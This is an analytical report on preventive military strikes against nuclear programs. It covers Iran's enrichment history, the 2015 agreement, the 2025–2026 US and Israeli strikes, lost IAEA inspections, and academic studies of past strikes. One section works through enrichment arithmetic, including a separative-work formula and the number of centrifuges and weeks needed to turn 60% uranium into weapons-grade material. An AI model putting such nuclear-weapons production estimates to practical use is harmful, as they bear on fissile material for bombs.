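Iran's reactions are easier to date. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections, and Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60% for the first time, and President Hassan Rouhani presented this as an answer to the sabotage. After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran said it would build the replacement inside nearby mountains. That site is now known as Pickaxe Mountain, and President Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s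 nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

These attacks were probably not the only reason Iran raised its enrichment level. It was also trying to get American sanctions lifted, and some of its politicians had already wanted higher enrichment. But Iran began enriching to 60% directly after an attack on the enrichment plant, and the 60% material is now the main source of concern.

### What the 2015 agreement bought

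In between, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers, took effect in January 2016. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium (weighed as uranium gas). It put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, sent roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants.

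The Obama administration calculated that the agreement raised "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2024, the American secretary of state put breakout time at one or two weeks.

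Iran and its critics agree on this sequence but not on who is to blame. Iran's delegate told the Security Council that the American withdrawal was the root of the crisis, according to a UN transcript. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argues that Iran did not have to respond by building up about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that this stockpile is why the bombing started. They can both be right, since the withdrawal removed Iran's reason to keep the limits, but Iran chose how far to exceed them.

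The agreement therefore kept Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb for roughly three and a half years, without an attack and with inspectors watching. Its opponents fairly objected that some limits would lapse after ten years, allowing Iran to expand its enrichment legally, but the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level would have lasted until 2031. Nobody can simply return to the old terms now, because Iran has since built much faster centrifuges and learned to enrich to 60%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in April 2026 that the 2015 accord could not be the basis for a new one, according to UN Geneva's *2015 nuclear deal ‘no basis’ for any new agreement with Iran* (2026).

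### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had built another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). During the twelve-day war, Israel struck nuclear sites and killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with Operation Midnight Hammer, in which B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit Isfahan.

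Iran had some warning of the American strikes. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. Satellites photographed trucks and bulldozers at Fordow on 19 June, and the imagery company Maxar found that Iran had sealed the tunnel entrances with dirt before the strikes. Some experts suspected that the trucks had also carried away enriched uranium. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) describes this evidence and the first American assessment of the damage.

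The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, assessed the damage one day after the American strikes, and someone leaked the assessment. According to people who had read it, the agency thought that the strikes had set Iran's program back only a few months, that the centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand. At Fordow the entrance had collapsed, but the underground halls had survived. The White House responded with a release titled *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025).

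An assessment made within a day, mostly from photographs, deserves little confidence. The word "obliterated" was also poorly defined. Vice President JD Vance argued that it applied even if Iran still had its uranium, as long as Iran could neither enrich it to 90% nor turn it into a weapon. Examining the craters cannot establish whether Iran can do either.

American agencies later judged the strikes more effective. In May 2026 the Miami Herald ran a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. It reported that the agencies' estimate of the time Iran needed to build a bomb was three to six months before the strikes and nine to twelve months after them. By that estimate, the strikes added between three and nine months.

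This estimate is of how long the work would take once Iran's leaders decided to build a bomb. In June 2025, American intelligence thought they had not decided to. If they had decided to in July 2025, by the same estimate they would have had one by about the middle of 2026.

### The reasons for the war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while American and Iranian diplomats were still negotiating over the nuclear program. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against American allies in the Gulf, where it also hit commercial data centers. The American administration gave several reasons for the war that are not very consistent with one another.

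Trump suggested that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* found no support for this. Satellite images showed that Iran had cleaned up some bombed sites and continued work at others that had not been attacked, but not that it had restarted any work close to producing bomb material. On 1 March the White House spoke of an "imminent nuclear threat". *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, from Senator Jon Ossoff's office, contrasts that phrase with what American intelligence officials were telling Congress. On 2 March Grossi said that the IAEA saw no structured program to make weapons.

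Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, contradicted the president in a written statement for a Senate hearing on 18 March. She wrote that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich (Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left this out of her spoken testimony, saying she lacked time, and told the senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. Under questioning she stood by the written version but added that Iran "maintained the intention to rebuild" (Jewish Insider, 2026). The next day she told a House committee that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. ABC News also quotes the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, who called Iran an "immediate threat", citing its missile buildup among other things.

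If Gabbard's testimony reflects what the agencies believed in February, they thought Iran intended to rebuild but was not yet doing so. That would make the nuclear threat a future one and the war preventive, as this report uses the term.

Another reason was Iran's missiles, which Trump claimed would soon be able to hit the United States. Michigan Public (2026) found no public intelligence to support this, and the DIA had concluded in the spring of 2025 that Iran would not have a long-range missile before 2035. But Iran could hit American bases in the region, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials also said they had to forestall an Iranian missile attack.

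According to an editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave several reasons for the timing of the American attack, beginning with what Iran would do if anyone attacked it. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) summarizes his point as a need to act before Israel struck and Iran retaliated against Americans. The American attack would have been pre-emption if Iran had been about to attack on its own initiative, but on this account America's own ally was about to provoke Iran. The United States could also have tried to restrain Israel. In late 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly came close to ordering new strikes but held off because he could not get American support (his office denies it).

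### Rubio's "shield"

Rubio also made an argument that does not depend on Iran having rebuilt anything: Iran was acquiring so many missiles and drones that soon nobody would be able to attack its nuclear program, whatever Iran did with it. The Washington Examiner's *White House deploys Marco Rubio to clarify messaging about Iran conflict* quotes him calling this "conventional shield" an "intolerable risk" and the war the "last best chance" to deal with it. On 30 March he listed the war's objectives as destroying Iran's air force, its navy, its ability to launch missiles, and its missile and drone factories, according to Small Wars Journal's *Rubio on Objectives in Iran* (2026). None of the four is a nuclear target, though the nuclear program was his reason for destroying them.

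This argument concerns C in the simple rule for striking. If the consequences of a strike will soon be too severe, a government may want to strike now even though the program itself is standing still. Begin made a similar calculation about Osirak, which he thought would be too dangerous to bomb once it was running.

It is doubtful that Iran was close to being safe from attack. Its missiles did not stop the bombers in June 2025 or in 2026, when the main fighting lasted about forty days. Rubio's case is stronger if the shield means the ability to retaliate. Iran could not defend its airspace, but it choked off the Strait of Hormuz, and ships there were still coming under attack in December. So C was already high in February, and more missiles would presumably have raised it further. But a government that acts on this argument also suffers the retaliation it is worried about.

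Removing a shield also helps only if someone can then destroy what it protected. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, told Reuters that the nuclear material is probably in deep tunnels that American bombs cannot penetrate. Supporters of the war can answer that Iran would have to bring the uranium out or build new plants to use it, and that weak air defenses would then leave either exposed. This is reasonable, but it depends on the United States noticing the activity in time.

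The argument also makes repeated attacks very easy to justify. A state that has been bombed will want more missiles whether or not it wants a nuclear weapon, and that reaction then becomes the reason to bomb it again.

Rubio seems to have believed the war was worth the political damage. In November he called it unpopular and said the easiest course would have been to "leave it for the next person to worry about", according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Brodie's expectation that politicians would leave such problems to their successors was wrong in this case.

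### From the ceasefire to December 2026

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad did not produce a lasting agreement (Gokmen, 2026). The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, starting on 13 April according to an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal in which Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. Grossi said the pledge would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). The United States suspended the blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, after the deal broke down.

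Low-level fighting continued through the autumn. American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, and the next day Bahrain and Kuwait reported that they were shooting down drones and other weapons, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade going as long as necessary, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that day. On 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Trump said the same day that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to that day's *Live Updates*. The uranium was still in Iran, and nobody was negotiating seriously about it.

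### What the bombs destroyed

To make a bomb, Iran has to mine uranium ore, mill it into a powder called yellowcake, convert the powder into a gas and enrich the gas in centrifuges. It then has to turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the metal into a core and surround the core with explosives. In *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, tracks the damage to each step. The table follows ECFR's findings, except for the entry on mining, which comes from Gokmen.

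| Step | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | None visible at the Saghand mine | Diggers still at work |
| Milling | Only plant, at Ardakan, probably destroyed | Older stocks of yellowcake |
| Conversion to gas | Only plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | Iran could build a hidden one |
| Centrifuges | Many of about 18,000 running machines probably destroyed | Nearly 4,000 idle machines, plus any at the uninspected Isfahan plant |
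| Enriched uranium | 440.9 kg at 60%, largely intact but much of it buried | Some may be at unknown sites |
| Conversion to metal | Main plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | Small laboratories, or a new plant fairly soon |
| Explosives testing | Strike probably pierced a test vessel at Taleghan 2 | Experience from earlier tests |
| Knowledge | Israel killed an estimated 11–20 scientists | The people they trained |

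The conversion plant at Isfahan was a chokepoint because Iran had no other. Losing it ten years earlier might have halted the nuclear program. But the loss of a chokepoint only holds up material that has not yet passed through it, and the 440.9 kilograms of uranium had already been through mining, milling, conversion and most of the enrichment.

A rough calculation shows how far along this uranium is. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of U-235 as enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, 42 kilograms of uranium contain 42 × 0.6 = 25.2 kilograms of U-235, so the stockpile is enough for about ten bombs. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of leftover material, the effort is

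P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in each.

1. Making 42 kilograms at 60% from natural uranium takes about 5,300 units, if the waste still contains 0.3% U-235.
2. Those 42 kilograms can then yield 24 kilograms at 90% and 18 kilograms of leftovers at 20%. This takes 24 × 1.76 + 18 × 0.83 − 42 × 0.08, or about 54 units.
3. Iran has therefore already done about 99% of the work.
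4. One of Iran's better centrifuges, the IR-6, does roughly 5 units a year. A group of 174 of them would need a little over three weeks per bomb. With the oldest model, at about 0.9 units a year, it would take around four months.

Real centrifuges run less smoothly than this, and Iran would have to recover the uranium and install the centrifuges without anyone noticing. But 174 centrifuges are less than 5% of the number that sat idle before the strikes. The bombing of Natanz and Fordow therefore did much more to stop Iran from building a large arsenal than to stop it from building a first bomb.

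The later steps, turning the gas into metal and building a device that works, may hold Iran back more, because Israel killed many of the people who knew most about them. Albright told Reuters that everyone agrees that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The judgment that designers gain from testing parts may be lost when they die, even if their drawings survive. He thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. The loss of expertise is the best argument that the strikes achieved more than the official estimates suggest, but it is nearly impossible to check because outsiders do not know how many other people Iran had trained.

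The location of the uranium stockpile matters just as much. ECFR reports that much of it probably lies under the rubble at Isfahan, and Reuters reports that the IAEA believes about half was in the tunnels there. American agencies say they are confident they would notice an attempt to dig it out, but they don't have the same confidence about tracking any uranium that Iran moved before the strikes.

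### Can all the assessments be true?

| Source and date | Judgment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The White House, June 2025 | Facilities "obliterated" | The bombed plants |
| DIA, June 2025 (leaked) | Delay of a few months | Time, one day after the American strikes |
| American agencies, after June 2025 | 9–12 months to a bomb, up from 3–6 | Time, if Iran decides to build |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | Enrichment "obliterated", no rebuilding | The bombed plants and Iran's activity |
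| American agencies, May 2026 | Still 9–12 months | Time, after the second campaign |
| ECFR, undated | Most production steps badly hit, uranium largely intact | Each step separately |
| IAEA, October 2026 | No repairs seen, uranium unverified | What satellites and reports can show |

Most of these judgments are compatible. Iran could have lost its known enrichment plants and still be a year or less from a bomb, because its uranium is already close to weapons grade and a small hidden plant could enrich it the rest of the way. The clearest disagreement is over the centrifuges. The DIA at first thought most had survived, while ECFR thinks they were largely destroyed. ECFR is more likely to be right because it had more time and evidence, but no inspector has been inside the halls to check.

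The American government's own analysts disagree that Iran's nuclear program was "obliterated", if that means Iran can no longer make a bomb. They estimated that the first campaign added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to make one, and that the second, much longer campaign added nothing they could measure. Reuters attributes the second result partly to the choice of targets. The United States concentrated on conventional forces and Iran's leadership, and few of the important nuclear sites that remained were easy and safe to destroy. On this measure q0 and q1 were almost the same in 2026, and a strike with no effect on the program is hard to justify at any positive C. The case for the war then depends on its effects on Iran's other weapons and its leaders' intentions.

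### The loss of inspection

Before June 2025 the IAEA could report Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but it then lost this ability very quickly. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency (UN News, 2025), and the president approved the decision a week later. According to an IAEA statement (2025), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were completely suspended and called this an inevitable result of the attacks.

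On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. But France, Germany and Britain had already begun the process of restoring UN sanctions, which took effect again at the end of the month. By November, the IAEA (2025) told its board, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked, but not to the bombed ones. The board censured Iran that month, and Araghchi declared the Cairo agreement over, blaming the Western powers.

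The new war made things worse. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council that the IAEA had reported no inspections on the ground under its safeguards agreement with Iran, as DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, records. In September 2026 inspectors spent four days at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for a weapon. (JNS calls this their only visit since June 2025, which overlooks the inspections that Grossi described in November of that year.)

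The plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 is a particular worry because the IAEA has never been inside it. In a confidential report in November 2026, the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

Iran's government says it will not readmit inspectors while it is under threat. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to bombed sites while refusing to condemn the bombing (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). Iran's mission in Vienna has also claimed that attackers could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Western governments call all this "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear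 sites*).

Iran has a weak legal case for making inspections conditional on a condemnation, because it is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no such condition. Its fear that disclosures will be used for targeting is easier to understand, since the bombing began the day after it declared a new plant. Israel had prepared its campaign long before and was almost certainly not reacting to the declaration, but the experience cannot have encouraged Iran to declare more. Iran may also be withholding access to use in bargaining, or because it has something to hide, and the refusal would look the same under any of these three motives.

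On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had not identified any activity to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in the attacks, but that it could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The first statement is good news, but it covers only the damaged facilities. Satellites can show new roofs, roads and piles of earth at known sites, but they would probably miss a few hundred centrifuges in an ordinary-looking hall elsewhere. A government that wanted to work in secret would also have good reason to leave the ruins alone, as Iraq did with Osirak.

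All this makes b, the probability of a real weapons program, harder to estimate than it was before the attacks, though it isn't evidence that Iran has such a hall. Debs and Monteiro treat this kind of uncertainty as a cause of preventive strikes. The bombing has therefore made more bombing easier to argue for, even if Iran has done nothing since.

### Does Iran want a bomb more or less than before?

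Elizabeth Hagedorn wrote in Al-Monitor in September 2026 that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing. Iran had no bomb when two nuclear-armed states attacked it twice in nine months, and its leaders may well conclude that a bomb would have prevented the attacks. The attackers also killed Khamenei, who had publicly declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. Nobody knows how firmly he meant it, but he had decades to order a bomb and apparently never did.

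Statements by Iranian politicians support this view. After the IAEA censured Iran in November 2025, lawmakers said leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was "on the table", according to Iran International. A year later Araghchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Iran also responded to sabotage in 2021 by enriching uranium further.

Rubio holds the opposite view. He claimed after the June deal that Iran had become willing to settle because it no longer had missiles and drones to hide behind, JNS's *Rubio* reports. Iran did pledge not to build a weapon. In November 2026 it said again that it was committed to resuming inspections once conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Neither Gabbard nor Grossi found any sign of rebuilding.

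The evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. Iran has denied wanting nuclear weapons for decades, so the June pledge added little. Iran also made it while the US Navy was blocking its ports, so LeMay's objection to a test ban signed under duress applies here. Talk of leaving the treaty could be a bargaining tactic, and Iran had not left by December 2026. Iran's leaders may have held off rebuilding only because they expect the United States to bomb whatever it sees them build, in which case they could still want nuclear weapons.

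The record of negotiation seems more informative. The United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it, and the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 both came during talks. In this case the stronger side has the commitment problem, because it cannot convince Iran that giving up the uranium would end the attacks. Without that assurance, even an Iranian leader with little interest in a bomb would hesitate to hand it over.

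The attacks have therefore probably made Iran want a bomb more, or at least the option of building one quickly, while making it riskier to pursue. Iraq is the nearest precedent, and it is discouraging, though imperfect. American satellites and Israeli agents watch Iran much more closely than they watched Saddam Hussein in 1981, but Iran also started with 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a stockpile he did not have.

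## When do states strike, and do strikes delay the bomb?

Anyone arguing for or against a strike can pick the case that suits them from the Soviet Union, China, Iraq, Syria and Iran. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, tried to avoid this by collecting every case they could find. They began in 2007, after Israel bombed Syria's reactor, according to their paper *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They wrote one study on when states attack nuclear programs or consider doing so, and another on whether the attacks delayed a bomb.

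### Counting strikes that never happened

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the final version in 2010.

Each observation is a pair of states in one year, with one state as the potential attacker and the other as the potential target. For 1981, for example, one observation records Israel's attack on Iraq, and a separate one treats Iraq as the potential attacker of Israel. Nearly all observations involve no attack.

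For strikes that nobody carried out, Fuhrmann and Kreps needed a rule for what counts as serious. Any one of these was enough:

- A leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, but no attack on the nuclear facilities followed.
- A government asked another government to help it attack a third state's facilities.
- Leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for a strike in private, either among themselves or with foreign officials who were also considering one.

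Indira Gandhi's approval of a raid on Kahuta meets the first condition. A Soviet plan to attack South Africa meets the second. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and, as Fuhrmann recounts, asked the United States to help it attack the Y Plant, where South Africa enriched uranium. The United States did not agree. Kennedy's remarks about China's plants seem to meet the third condition.

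The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it excludes the Soviet threats against China in 1969 and the American debates about attacking the Soviet Union after August 1949.

### Who is at risk of attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or seriously consider attacking it, if the two have fought before, if the rival is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverge. They think each of these makes the rival's bomb look more threatening. A government that has already fought its rival can easily imagine the rival using a bomb in the next war. Autocrats have few institutions to restrain them, so other governments expect them to take more risks. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, believed that Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behavior magnified the danger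 of an Iraqi bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps consider such fears somewhat overblown, but leaders act on them.

The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is logistic, as is usual for rare yes-or-no outcomes, each one-unit increase in past conflict multiplies the odds that one state will attack the other's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, by about 17 (e^2.845). For example, if a pair of states had a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an event in a given year (an invented figure), an otherwise identical pair one unit higher on the measure of past conflict would have a chance of about 17 in 1,000.

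The 95% confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from about 2.4 to 124. If the model is right, past violence very probably raises the odds, but the data are consistent with anything from roughly a doubling to a hundredfold increase. Even at the high figure, most violent rivals would not attack each other's nuclear sites in most years.

Fuhrmann observes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic one, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, also considered building the bomb or built it. But several of those democracies were allies of the states best able to attack them. The United States would not have bombed British reactors in the early 1950s, and the alliance explains that at least as well as British democracy does. The pattern is also weaker among strikes that states considered, since Egypt planned to attack Israel and Pakistani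 officials thought about attacking India, both democracies.

In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they got 2.844962 for past violent conflict, which matches the published figure. The entry classes the result as "computationally reproducible, not checked". The rerun confirmed that the figure comes from that data and code. It did not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly, or whether a different but equally reasonable model would give a similar answer.

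### Did the costs deter anyone?

Fuhrmann and Kreps's most surprising finding is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a rival's bomb is dangerous enough. In the simple rule for striking, L would then matter a great deal and C very little.

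This is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on the Soviet Union and China, in which officials repeatedly raised the drawbacks of striking. In his own survey of the cases, Fuhrmann also attributes several decisions not to strike partly to expected drawbacks, though he adds in a note that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

Three strikes that governments considered and then dropped help explain the discrepancy.

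**Dimona, 1967.** During the crisis before the Six-Day War, Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, possibly with Soviet help. Egyptian reconnaissance planes flew over the reactor in May, which alarmed Israel's leaders. According to Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002), Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, planned an air offensive for 27 May, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser canceled it after learning from the Soviets that Israel knew. An attack would no longer have been a surprise and would have made Egypt the aggressor. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

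Historians disagree about how much Dimona mattered in Egypt's planning. An Egyptian strike on Dimona might also have come too late, since Avner Cohen concludes in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel had improvised two crude nuclear devices by the eve of the 1967 war.

**Kahuta, 1982–87.** Indira Gandhi twice dropped the idea of attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant, and her son and successor, Rajiv, revived it in 1986–87. Fuhrmann quotes the Indian fear that "the international community would condemn us", but a more direct reason for caution was that Pakistan might strike back. Pakistani officials considered attacking India's nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis, and India's main nuclear research center is at Trombay, on the edge of Mumbai.

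In December 1988 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, signed an agreement that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. The two governments began exchanging lists of those facilities in 1992. No court could enforce the agreement, but each side could punish a violation by attacking the other's facilities in return.

**Yongbyon, 1994.** The IAEA had found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and wanted special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading its reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel held enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, then the American secretary of defense, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The Pentagon had a plan to destroy the site with precision weapons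 and was confident that it would work.

American commanders also told President Bill Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war, according to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* (1997). South Korea had itself considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991, but its president opposed an American strike in 1994. That June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and brought back the offer of a freeze, which led to the Agreed Framework. The United States and its allies promised North Korea power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty.

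Kahuta and Yongbyon were concentrated targets, rather like Osirak, and the potential attackers could probably have wrecked them. But in 1981 Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to Israel, whereas Pakistan could bomb Trombay and North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. A comparison of so few cases proves little, but it suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered.

The statistical finding can still be correct, because Fuhrmann and Kreps count attacks and serious considerations as the same outcome. Imagine 200 pairs of rivals, half of them with a target that could retaliate severely:

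| Expected retaliation | Pairs | Only considered a strike | Attacked | Attacked or considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In this invented example, the risk of retaliation prevented every attack on the more dangerous targets. An analyst who looks only at the last column will find that this risk makes no difference, because a strike that a government plans but cancels over the risk counts the same as one it carries out.

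The finding therefore applies best to the stage at which leaders start to think about a strike. Leaders did consider attacking rivals like North Korea, which is evidence that the prospect of retaliation did not make strikes unthinkable. Finding out what turns a plan into an attack would require comparing the attacks only with strikes that were considered but not carried out, which leaves perhaps two dozen cases. With so few, a model could easily miss a real effect. Rivals that can retaliate severely are also often the ones whose bombs look most threatening, so the two influences are hard to separate.

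### Hidden deliberations

Counting the strikes that states considered is clearly better than ignoring them, but historians know only about those that left evidence. They know about American deliberations from declassified memos, and about Soviet interest in the Y Plant largely because Moscow asked Washington for help. A government that planned alone and kept its files closed would probably not appear in the data. The United States may therefore look more inclined than other states to consider preventive strikes simply because it has opened more of its records.

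The definition also covers very different degrees of seriousness. A cabinet member who argues for a strike in one meeting counts the same as a prime minister who approves a raid and calls it off at the last minute. Some requests for help may have been bluffs or attempts to learn what another government would tolerate.

The completed attacks are more visible, but they involve few targets. Every attack up to 2000 that Fuhrmann lists against a state without nuclear weapons targeted the program of Nazi Germany, Iraq or Iran. Iraq bombed Bushehr several times during a single war, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998. These raids are not independent evidence about what leads states to attack, since the list would be much shorter if Saddam Hussein had lost power in 1979.

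### What the attacks achieved

In their second study, "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found modest delays after the peacetime attacks. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against the heavy-water plant in Norway is the best known of the wartime cases. Germany's reactor design used heavy water to slow down neutrons, and the plant was its only source. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs blew up the production cells in February 1943, but the Germans repaired them within months. The Allies bombed the plant in November, which set production back another few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway. The campaign clearly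 reduced Germany's supply of heavy water. It probably did not prevent a German bomb, because Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build one and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. If q0, the chance of a bomb without a strike, is already close to zero, even a perfect attack can barely lower it.

The table lists the later strikes in Fuhrmann's survey on states without nuclear weapons, apart from Israel's.

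| Attacker and date | Target | Damage | Probable effect on a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1980 | Osirak, Iraq | Minor | None |
| Iraq, from 1984 | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Different in each raid | Little, since the plant was unfinished and meant for electricity |
| United States, 1991 | Tuwaitha and other sites, Iraq | Heavy at some sites, none at others | Interrupted the program, which inspectors then dismantled |
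| United States, 1993 | Zaafaraniyah enrichment site, Iraq | Heavy enough to curtail one enrichment method | Small, since inspectors were already taking the program apart |
| United States and Britain, 1998 | One plant with machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | Unclear | None apparent, since Iraq had no active weapons program |

The 1998 campaign, Operation Desert Fox, may even have made it harder to know what Iraq was doing. UN inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back until late 2002. In the meantime American officials convinced themselves that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

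Peacetime and wartime attacks should be analyzed separately because attackers choose them differently. In peacetime, an attacker risks starting a war, so it has good reason to wait for a strike that is likely to work. Once a war is under way, most of that risk no longer applies, and bombing a nuclear site can make sense even if the raid has only a slight chance of helping. Attackers may also have other reasons to bomb a site. Iraq, for example, hit Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Many wartime attacks will therefore have poor prospects, and their low success rate is a poor predictor of how well a carefully prepared peacetime raid can work.

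The peacetime evidence is extremely limited, however. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, apparently excluding the raids of 1993 and 1998. Scholars still dispute whether the Osirak strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened one, and Syria's civil war makes it impossible to isolate the lasting effect of the strike on al-Kibar. "Peacetime strikes cause a modest delay" is a reasonable summary of these two cases, but two cases are too few to support a general rule.

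Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks that delayed a program came well before a bomb was imminent. This makes sense, because at that stage a program may still depend on one reactor and one foreign supplier, and losing the supplier can matter as much as losing the reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that strikes sometimes stigmatized a program, as when France refused to keep helping Iraq after 1981. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify under international law and the most likely to bring condemnation. It may also hit a state that would never have built a bomb, since b is usually lower at an early stage, though a government that waits for better evidence will tend to face a harder target.

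### Attackers choose easy targets

Even perfect data on past strikes would probably overstate what the next one could achieve, because governments tend to attack when they expect success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten rivals have nuclear programs. Two depend on a single site, and bombing it would delay them by five years. The other eight have spread out their work, so bombing would delay them by only six months. If governments strike only the first two, the average delay from past strikes is five years. The average over all ten would be (2 × 5 + 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.4 years, and a government considering a strike on one of the remaining eight should expect a delay of six months.

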